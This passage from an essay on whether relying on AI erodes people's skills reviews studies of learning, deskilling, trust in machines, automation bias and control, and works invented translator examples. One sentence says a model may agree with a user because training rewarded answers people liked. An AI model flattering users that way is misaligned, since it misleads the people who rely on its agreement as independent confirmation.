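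Adults can fail to learn new skills for work in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. A randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write all the code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without help.

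The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (Shen and Tamkin's paper also gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The programmers with the assistant didn't finish significantly faster on average, partly because some of them spent up to eleven minutes writing questions for it. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code. A typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while a typical programmer with it ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think much of the learning came from working through errors.

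They also watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the people with an assistant into six groups.

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
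| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had the assistant find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The programmers who had the assistant write everything finished about two and a half minutes faster than those who asked only about concepts, but scored 26 points lower on the quiz. However, one group had only four people, and these programmers, too, chose how to work. Curious people may be more likely both to ask about concepts and to do well on quizzes.

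Of the 52 participants, 29 had been programming for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) describes the group as mostly junior. The result is therefore not just a warning about beginners. These 29 were beginners only at Trio, and experienced programmers become beginners again whenever they have to learn a new library. The study's main weakness is that the quiz came straight after the tasks and tested what people had picked up in about half an hour. Anthropic, which sells an AI system for programming, employs Tamkin and supported Shen's work. The company had little to gain from this result, which is a modest reason to trust the finding.

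### When people learn more with AI

Other experiments, however, suggest that practising with AI can improve a skill. Lira and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Not Cheating*, had people practise writing cover letters, some with an AI tool and some alone. Those who had practised with the tool improved more on a later test without it, although they had spent less time and typed less. In a further experiment, the advantage was still there a day later. People who had only read an AI-written letter, which they could not edit, improved about as much as those who had practised with the tool.

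*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning* (Kestin and colleagues, 2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with well-taught classes in a Harvard physics course of 194 students. Judging by their test results, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, and they took less time. But these were able students at a selective university, and they took the tests soon after the lessons.

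*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) contrasts the mathematics experiment with a field study in which inexperienced employees seem to have kept what they learned with AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) reports such a result. It followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI system that suggested replies. When the system failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. The company did not introduce the system at random. Also, agents who answer similar questions all day see the same good replies again and again, so this may be an unusually good job in which to learn from a machine.

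The cover-letter writers learned more, while the mathematics students learned less. One plausible explanation is that a reader can see most of what makes a letter good, such as that it opens with the job, mentions two relevant achievements and stops. The answer to a fraction problem doesn't show the method, as Danaher said of the calculator. If this is right, a trainee translator could learn a fair amount about English style from a machine's drafts, but much less about how to work out what an obscure Portuguese sentence means.

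Good design can therefore help, at least while people are learning. Rosen (2026) similarly concludes in *Is AI making us dumber?* that tools which guide people rather than answer for them may help them keep their skills. But the tutor in Turkey had an advantage that most tutors lack, because students couldn't switch to an ordinary chatbot during the lesson, as they can at home. Liu and colleagues consider such tools "band-aids" because the temptation to ask for the answer remains. They want developers to build concern for users' long-term abilities into the systems themselves. That would help only if people also preferred such systems, and a student with a homework deadline may not.

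### Losing a skill already held

The most widely cited evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

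Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The clinics used it on some days and switched it off on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations unaided. The researchers compared these with unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (795 examinations) to 22.4% (648 examinations). The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

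A drop of six percentage points is serious, because doctors who find fewer adenomas have more patients who later develop cancer. But to know how much of the drop the AI caused, one would have to know what would have happened without it:

effect of AI = change in clinics that adopted it − change in similar clinics that didn't

Budzyń and colleagues measured only the first of these changes, a fall of 6.0 points. If the rate had also fallen by 4 points in similar clinics without AI, the reduction due to AI would be 2 points, whereas if it had risen by 2 points there, the reduction would be 8. The study included no such clinics, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

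AI may not have been the only thing that changed. On 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme. This freed appointments, and the clinics took in patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, in the three months after the system arrived, compared with 795 in the three months before. The new patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and AI was still associated with a lower rate. But they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients. They also didn't know how long the doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, and doctors may have looked less carefully because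 they were busier.

In the examinations that used AI, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% the doctors had managed without it a few months before. Randomised trials have found that such systems raise the rate by about 8 points on average, which would have taken these clinics to about 36%. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that AI could not make up for it. It seems at least as likely that the new patients had fewer adenomas to find, which would also explain part of the drop in unaided examinations.

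Chance may also explain part of the fall at the clinic that started with the highest detection rate. Its rate fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%, and rates at the other clinics fell by less. A clinic can have an exceptionally good three months partly through luck, and it is unlikely to be as lucky in the next three. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and most of the other weaknesses, and they call for randomised trials.

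Even if AI caused the whole drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After decades of experience, they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the system was off. That would be more like the after-effect in the fraction experiments, except that the doctors lost access to the system every few days instead of once. A missed adenoma is just as serious for the patient either way, but the remedy is different. A clinic can deal with inattention by warning its doctors or leaving the system on, while a doctor who has lost the skill needs retraining.

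Later evidence is more reassuring. Okumura and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed 53 doctors over three years through 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas continued to improve in their unaided examinations, and the others showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either, but its weakness is the reverse of the Polish study's, because doctors gain experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of methods for finding the disease early, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent and mentions a prospective trial that found neither loss nor gain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a broader review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, identified only the Polish study as direct evidence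 of lost skill.

### Surveys and brain recordings

Two other studies often come up in discussions of deskilling, although neither measured it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 people who used generative AI at work, who gave 936 examples of how they had used it. People said they had done less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they were more confident in their own.

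The survey's figures are people's own estimates of their effort at one point in time. Someone who finds a task boring may trust the machine with it and also think little about it, without the trust causing the lack of thought. Most tools are also meant to reduce effort, so evidence of harm would have to show that the work was worse or that the person later became less able to do it. The survey is mainly relevant to premise 4, since people who are sure of a machine seem to check it less.

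The second study received much more press coverage. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people in the Boston area to write short essays in three sessions while electrodes on their scalps recorded electrical activity in the brain. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used neither. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was less closely coordinated. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of the 18 who had written unaided. In a fourth session, people from the ChatGPT group wrote without it, and their connectivity was still weaker than that of people who had written unaided from the start.

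The difficulty with quoting is believable, since people remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. The brain recordings are much less informative. Only 18 people came back for the fourth session, and those who had always written unaided had already practised it for three sessions, so the difference may reflect practice rather than damage. Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret, because a brain may also show it when doing less work or doing familiar work efficiently. In a comment on the paper, Stankovic and colleagues (2026) criticise the small sample, the analysis of the recordings and inconsistencies in how the results are reported. Kosmyna and colleagues call their result an accumulation of "cognitive debt", which implies later consequences, but nobody followed the participants to see whether there were any.

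Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, cites a survey of American health workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measured fear of skill loss rather than the loss itself. These workers may be right, and they know their work better than most researchers do. But they may misjudge how much they have forgotten, as the mathematics students in Turkey misjudged how much they had learned.

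### Skills and basic capacities

Some headlines go further and claim that AI makes people less intelligent. This would mean a decline in basic capacities such as attention and working memory (the ability to hold several things in mind at once). Unlike knowing how to use Trio, these capacities are needed for almost everything a person does.

Psychologists have good reason to doubt that disuse weakens capacities such as working memory, because decades of trying to improve them through training have had little success. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons et al., 2016) reviewed the evidence that companies selling such programs relied on. People got better at the exercises they practised, but there was little evidence that they got better at anything else. If weeks of training barely improve working memory, a few months of letting a chatbot write emails probably won't harm it much.

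The inference could be wrong, since a capacity might be easier to lose than to gain. Schooling also seems to be an exception. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by one to five points. A child who lets a machine do most of her schoolwork for ten years might miss some of that benefit. For adults, the worry about losing skills is much better founded than the worry about losing intelligence, and premise 3 depends only on the worry about skills. The translator could have an excellent memory and perfect concentration and still be unable to translate a novel.

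### From weeks to years

Most of the experiments with AI lasted less than two hours, but a few measured effects over a longer period. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, had 120 undergraduates study a topic with or without ChatGPT and gave them a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5%, and the others scored 68.5%. This is some evidence that a gap in learning can last for weeks, though the study covered only one course and tested what students remembered rather than what they could do.

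The evidence on skill loss over years is better, but it is mostly about skills that people stopped using for other reasons. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998) combined the results of earlier experiments on people who had learned a skill and then stopped practising it. After more than a year, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations on average, so the average person did worse than about 92% of the group had done at the start. Mental skills faded more than physical ones. This strongly supports the first half of premise 3, but the people in these experiments had generally just learned the skill. Someone who has practised for twenty years may keep much more of it.

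Airline pilots are a closer comparison, because they are experts who hand much of their work to an autopilot. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation switched off. The pilots mostly handled the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of where the aircraft was without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying had more trouble with these tasks. The study can't show how good the pilots used to be, because it had no earlier test of them. But it suggests that someone who watches a machine attentively may keep skills that an inattentive user loses.

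Drivers may lose the skill of finding their way in a similar manner. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual Use of GPS Negatively Impacts Spatial Memory During Self-Guided Navigation*, tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation most had the poorest spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. The researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satellite navigation most in the meantime. The follow-up group was very small, and the researchers did not assign drivers to use satellite navigation, so other differences between the drivers could explain the results.

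The claim that unused skills fade over months and years is well supported, and some experts who rely on automation show the expected weaknesses. Studies of generative AI provide good evidence of an after-effect lasting minutes and of missed learning within a lesson, and some evidence that missed learning lasts for weeks. None of the studies above spent years comparing experienced writers, translators or programmers who delegated their work to language models with similar people who didn't. The invented example of report writers who fell from 100 unaided reports a month to 70 could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic. The three months allowed for retraining them was also a guess, because none of the AI studies measured how quickly people recover with practice. None of them compared the skills people lost with the ones they gained either, such as a translator's improved editing.

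Such a trial will become harder to run. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter of the next group still did. The researchers eventually moved to another recruitment platform, where they could record everyone's screen for an hour. A study of skill loss would have to keep its comparison group away from AI for years.

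## When trust in a machine is justified

Premise 4 of the argument is that people come to trust output that they are less able to check. This should worry us only if the trust is unjustified, and we rightly trust many things we can't check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between trust being justified and trust being plausible, meaning that the conditions for it exist. Some philosophers think that trust in a machine isn't even plausible.

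### Trust and reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with a colleague who walks past your door every day at five to twelve, which you use as your signal to go and teach. If he doesn't appear one day, you may be late, but you have no complaint against him. If he had promised to knock and didn't, you could feel betrayed. Baier thought we can't trust objects, only rely on them, because they can disappoint us but not betray us.

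Baier thought that to trust people is to credit them with goodwill. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor simply for being professional. Katherine Hawley later proposed that we trust people when we believe they have made a commitment and rely on them to keep it. A translation program seems to have neither goodwill nor commitments.

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) concludes that we can rely on AI but can't trust it. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is a prediction based on past performance. AI can satisfy that account, but Ryan thinks it really describes reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They can rely on him while the penalties last, but they would be wrong to trust him. An AI system lacks even that fear, because nothing matters to it, and it isn't a suitable target for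 blame when it fails. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion about AI in medicine.

Ryan was responding to a European Commission expert group that had called for "trustworthy AI". He worries that this phrase makes it too easy for companies to avoid responsibility. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer should not be able to blame the car.

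Giubilini, writing on an Oxford ethics blog, supports the distinction with an example from the philosopher Richard Holton. A climber can pull herself up by a rope or by a friend's hand. Even if the two are equally reliable, she trusts only the friend and wouldn't feel betrayed by the rope.

Nguyen uses climbing ropes to argue the opposite. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and they feel something much sharper than disappointment when one fails. In Nguyen's view, one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude, in which we rely on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. We trust the ground in this sense when we walk across it thinking about something else. In a field full of gopher holes, we still rely on the ground, but we test each step and so don't trust it. Nguyen suggests that we use this attitude to make outside things part of our own functioning, much as Otto did with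 his notebook. When they fail, we feel betrayed, as we might by our own memory or shaking hands. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, similarly argues that the most basic kind of trust extends to objects and surroundings as well as people.

Both sides can be largely right, since Nguyen accepts that trust in people may also involve goodwill or commitment. Ryan's sense of trust matters after a mistake, when the client wants somebody to answer for it. Premise 4 depends on Nguyen's sense, which concerns whether the translator still checks the machine's drafts. If she passes them on unread, it makes no difference to the client whether philosophers call her attitude trust or reliance.

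### Depending on experts

Nguyen thinks people with limited time and attention must often stop asking questions. Hardwig (1985) makes a stronger claim about knowledge in *Epistemic Dependence*, where he lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, including that smoking causes lung cancer. Even if he could have gathered the evidence for any one of these beliefs, he couldn't have done so for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He also struggled with first-year calculus, so he may never be able to follow the evidence for relativity.

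Hardwig nevertheless thinks that such beliefs can be rational. A layman can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if he doesn't know or understand the expert's reasons. He can check one expert only by asking others, for example several doctors about the local cardiologists, and this makes him dependent on more people. If he insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

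Hardwig's expert has earned deference by carrying out an inquiry, and Hardwig insists that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. His argument therefore doesn't justify deferring to a machine merely because it knows more than we do. A language model's answer may derive from people who had the evidence, from people who were guessing, or from no source at all, and it may read equally well in each case.

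We trust thermometers, even though they don't carry out inquiries, because other people have tested them. Similarly, a patient could have good reasons to believe that doctors have tested a diagnostic program and found it reliable. Hardwig's account therefore allows for justified trust in AI, but the justification depends on what people have done to establish that the system works.

### What stands behind an expert

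People who can't judge an expert's reasoning can still consider her track record, what her peers think of her, the penalties she would face for bad work, and what she stands to lose. These grounds for trust apply to AI systems to very different degrees.

A track record is potentially the best support for trusting a machine. A translation agency could test its system in an afternoon on ten thousand sentences with known good translations. But the result applies only to that version of the system and that kind of text. Suppliers replace their models frequently, and a system that does well on news articles may do badly on medical leaflets. A human translator's record is much smaller, but it belongs to the same person from one year to the next.

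Peers can help too. Specialists can examine a system's output, and rival companies have good reason to publicise its failures.

Courts can punish the company that sells a program, though not the program itself. Ryan would say that fear of penalties makes the company only reliable rather than trustworthy, as it does the sexist employer. That is fair, but the employer's workers are still better off with the law, and a client who wants an accurate leaflet has reason to welcome penalties that make one more likely. In practice, this protection is weak because AI companies' terms of service usually disclaim liability for wrong answers.

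The translator also has a stake in the result, because a badly wrong leaflet would embarrass her and might lose her the client. A company with a billion users will hardly notice one bad leaflet. It has a strong incentive to be right on average but almost none to get this client's leaflet right, so the client needs someone else who cares about the result. At present the translator fills that role, as long as she still checks the translation.

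### When checking pays

Whether she should check depends on how good she is at it. The following figures are invented. The agency's system translates 1,000 passages and gets 950 right. The translator reads all of them. She catches 60% of the 50 errors, which is 30, but she also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct passages, which is 47.5 on average. She then retranslates everything she has rejected and gets 80% of it right:

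950 − 47.5 + 0.8 × (30 + 47.5) = 964.5

Her checking adds only 14.5 correct passages because most of the passages she rejects were already correct, and she makes a fifth of those wrong.

Now suppose that her skill fades from lack of practice. She catches only 20% of the errors, and gets only 60% of her retranslations right:

950 − 47.5 + 0.6 × (10 + 47.5) = 937

She repairs 6 wrong passages but spoils 19 good ones, which leaves 13 fewer good passages than if she had never checked. Losing either skill alone would have cancelled the benefit of checking.

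| The translator | Errors caught | Retranslations right | Passages right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check | None | None | 950 |
| Checks with full skill | 60% | 80% | 964.5 |
| Has become worse at spotting errors | 20% | 80% | 948.5 |
| Has become worse at translating | 60% | 60% | 949 |
| Has become worse at both | 20% | 60% | 937 |

Checking can also stop helping because the machine improves. If the system got 990 passages right, the translator would reduce that to 984.9 even with her full skill. With these figures, her checking does more harm than good once the system is right more than about 98% of the time.

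A translator whose skills have faded therefore has a good reason to stop checking. But if she stops, she gets even less practice and becomes less able to take the work back, so she can end up dependent on the system even if her trust in it is justified at every step. Suppose an update then makes the system worse, so that it gets only 900 passages right. She could have raised this to 939 with her old skills, but her checking would now lower it to 894, so she does best to accept the system's output. She and the agency may not even notice that the system has got worse, because her checking is what would have revealed it.

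The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. The translator with faded skills spoils about three passages for each one she repairs, so checking would still be worthwhile if the errors she repairs are more than about three times as serious as the ones she introduces. A wrong dose in a medical leaflet could easily be that much worse than a clumsy sentence. Reading all 1,000 passages at five minutes each also takes 83 hours, so even at full skill each extra correct passage takes nearly six hours, not counting the time she spends retranslating. That is far too long for restaurant menus, but might be worthwhile for a leaflet about insulin.

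She can also check only the passages where the system is most likely to be wrong. Suppose 40 of the 50 errors are in 100 passages with legal or medical terms. If she checks only these, she ends up with 968.6 correct passages at full skill, more than when she checked everything, with a tenth of the reading. Even with faded skills she ends up with 953.6. This is the advantage of calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. To calibrate trust this way, the agency has to keep testing its system to learn where it tends to fail.

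### Following a machine into error

People don't usually make such calculations, and experiments suggest that they often follow a machine even when they have the evidence to correct it. Psychologists call this automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, gave professional pilots in a flight simulator a false warning of an engine fire while their other instruments showed nothing wrong. All the pilots who received the warning shut the engine down, although they said in interviews that they wouldn't do so on such a warning alone.

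Automation can also lead people to miss a problem because no alarm has gone off. In Metzger and Parasuraman's (2005) *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, experienced controllers worked with a device that predicted conflicts, in which aircraft come too close to one another. When the device missed a conflict, far fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device.

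Experience only partly protects people from a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 45%. These radiologists could judge the X-rays for themselves, so a machine can mislead people even when they haven't lost the skill to do the task.

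Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people respond to wrong answers from a chatbot, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people tried seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of the participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some puzzles correctly and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the others.

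People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

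The 80% figure overstates how much people surrendered, because some who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake by themselves. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of anyway, and those who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence. If all of the drop came from puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, their accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

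Consulting the chatbot wasn't foolish, either. Participants had no warning that it would often be wrong. Although about half of its answers were wrong, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, slightly more than those who worked alone. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it the same way, they would have solved about 69%.

The effect on confidence is harder to defend. People with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, a gain about twice as large as their gain in accuracy. People were not significantly less confident when the chatbot had been wrong more often. They weren't adjusting their trust to its reliability, perhaps because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

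Shaw and Nave tested this in an experiment with 450 people. They paid some of them for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This paid group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers when they consulted it, while the others rejected 20%. But when the chatbot was set to be wrong, the paid group solved only 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% when they had to work alone. Overall, they did no better with the chatbot than without it.

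The researchers also propose a theory in which AI is a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where they work, tells managers that AI influences today's decisions as much as the other two. The experiments don't establish anything so general. No group received confident wrong answers from a person, so the results don't show whether people surrender to a machine more readily than to a clever friend.

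People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the program do better. People in that study could see the errors, while Shaw and Nave's participants usually couldn't. This may partly explain why the results differ, and it suggests that fluent systems with hidden errors will get more trust than they deserve.

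Premise 4 is about change over time, which none of these experiments tested because none followed people as their skills declined. They do show that people often fail to correct a machine even when they have the skill to do so, so the danger doesn't depend on deskilling. If skills also fade, the calculation above suggests that premise 4 will often hold, and that people will sometimes be right to behave as it predicts.

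### Getting people to check

One remedy for overreliance is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals with healthier ones, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Across these three designs, people followed fewer wrong suggestions than when they immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation. But they still followed some, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The designs also helped people who enjoy thinking hard more than others, even though they probably needed the least help.

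Committing to an answer before seeing the machine's also keeps people in practice. But it takes much longer when producing an answer is most of the work. A radiologist loses little time by assessing an X-ray before seeing the software's assessment. If the translator had to translate every page before seeing the machine's draft, the machine would save her almost no time. She could do this only for a sample of pages, or for the few sentences in each text where a mistake would matter most.

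Explanations often fail to help people judge when to trust a machine. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a system's recommendation whether or not it was right. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same with language models, but people did better when they had a source they could check or when the explanation contained an inconsistency they could notice. This fits Hardwig's account, since a source lets the reader trace a claim back towards somebody with evidence, whereas an explanation may only make the answer sound better supported.

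Lumbroso proposes that a system should state, for every important choice, what would have led it to choose differently. A translation system might report that it used "solicitor" because the client is in London, and would have used "attorney" for a client in New York. The translator can check where the client is, and can change the location to see whether the system changes the word. She could still miss a false reason, but she has something to test. The proposal is reasonable but has little evidence so far. Lumbroso supports it mainly with episodes from his own work, which he describes as illustrations rather than controlled evidence.

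Shaw and Nave's results support giving people feedback, but immediate feedback is easy only when somebody already knows the answer. Airport security partly solves this problem with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a harmless suitcase, then shows the screener whether she caught it. A translation agency could similarly plant errors in its translations, as long as it removed them before delivery. This would keep its translators alert and let it measure what share of errors they catch, which it needs to know to decide whether their checking is worthwhile.

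### When a person and a machine agree

When a translator and a machine reach the same answer separately, each seems to confirm the other. As with two human translators, how much this is worth depends on whether their mistakes are independent. Suppose that a clause has two possible readings, and that the translator and the machine each choose the right one 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

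0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01) = 98.8%

But the machine learned from human writing, and so did she. Perhaps an old dictionary gives the wrong meaning for an idiom. She learned it there, and so did many of the translators whose pages trained the model. Suppose that in half of all cases the two rely on the same source and so are right or wrong together, while in the other half their errors are independent. When they agree, the probability that they are right is then

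(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 94.0%

If they always relied on the same source, agreement would leave her at 90%, where she started. Hardwig makes the related point that if a layman believes something only because an expert does, the case for it is no stronger than before, although it now has two believers. Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure what it said was true.

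It is hard to tell how far a person's errors overlap with a model's, but the overlap between models is easier to measure. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A second chatbot's agreement with the first is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from an independent source.

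Users can also increase the overlap. If the translator asks the model whether her reading is right, it may agree partly because its training rewarded answers that people liked. If she reads the model's answer first, she may agree for the reasons that misled Shaw and Nave's participants. She learns more from agreement if she decides first, then asks a neutral question. She learns even more by asking the author what the sentence means, because the author's knowledge of it doesn't come from the dictionary.

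Disagreement, by contrast, shows that at least one of the two has made a mistake, even when they share many sources. A user with limited time should check the points of disagreement first.

### Machines that sound like people

Many critics suspect people trust chatbots too much because chatbots sound human. Research on why people attribute minds to things, reviewed in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), gives good reason to expect this. In a classic experiment, people who watched triangles and circles moving on a screen described a scene of pursuit and fear. Language is a much stronger cue than movement, since until recently only people could hold a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues compare the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud, and think people may respond to it even when they know they are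 using a program. Designers can strengthen the impression with names, voices and the word "I".

The evidence that a human-like manner affects people is strongest for what they feel and report. This doesn't mean that they accept more wrong answers, since someone can find a chatbot charming and still check its arithmetic. In *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), 100 people used a driving simulator. Those whose self-driving car had a name, a gender and a voice reported trusting it more than those whose car drove itself without these features. But the voice may also have told them what the car was doing, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

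For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions and answers from a simulated AI search engine. When the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, people agreed with the system less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

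A human-like manner can therefore raise or lower trust, depending on what the system expresses. Studies have shown its effect on stated trust more clearly than its effect on errors. Shaw and Nave's experiments can't show the effect of manner, because every chatbot answer came in the same conversational form. A machine that expresses doubt would be very useful to the translator if the doubt appeared mostly beside its mistakes, but she would soon learn to ignore doubt that appeared beside every sentence.

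## Whether people keep control of what they hand over

People can reasonably trust a machine without checking its work if they can stop it and get the work done some other way. According to Premise 5, people have little control over a task if they can neither check it nor take it back. But control consists of four abilities: setting what a system aims at, noticing when it goes wrong, correcting it, and taking the task back. People can lose any one of these without losing the others.

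### Four abilities

Suppose a translation agency's client wants a contract translated word for word, even if it reads badly, because lawyers will argue over the wording. The supplier trained the agency's system to write smooth English, and it keeps doing so whatever the translator tells it. She can see every departure from the original and can fix it or translate the contract herself, so the only control she lacks is over the system's aim.

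A translator may set the right goal for a machine translation of a medical leaflet and still miss a wrong dose in a sentence that reads well. She may know how to correct the dose, and be able to translate the whole leaflet herself, but not notice the mistake.

In Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and then forgets the word that stops it. He chose the task, he can see the house flooding, and he could fetch water himself, but he can't correct what the broom is doing. The report-writing firm chooses what its reports are about and finds and corrects the errors, but it can't take the task back because it no longer has enough writers to manage without its AI system.

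Noticing faults matters most, because people rarely correct a system or take back a task when they think it is working well. Being able to take a task back also strengthens the other forms of control, since a supplier is more likely to fix a fault for a customer who can leave.

### Wiener on machines that finish first

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose control of a machine simply because it is fast. He also thought that draughts-playing programs had already refuted those who dismissed Butler's fears by saying that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody put in. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it, using tactics its author hadn't foreseen.

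Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but a machine can finish its task before they do, and then their criticism comes too late to matter. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output. He may go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The machine did what he asked, but he asked for bottles when he wanted profit. If a machine acts too quickly for us to interfere, Wiener concluded, we had better be sure that we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

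An off switch doesn't ensure control of a fast machine, because the owner may not know when to press it. Wiener compares the owner to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position.

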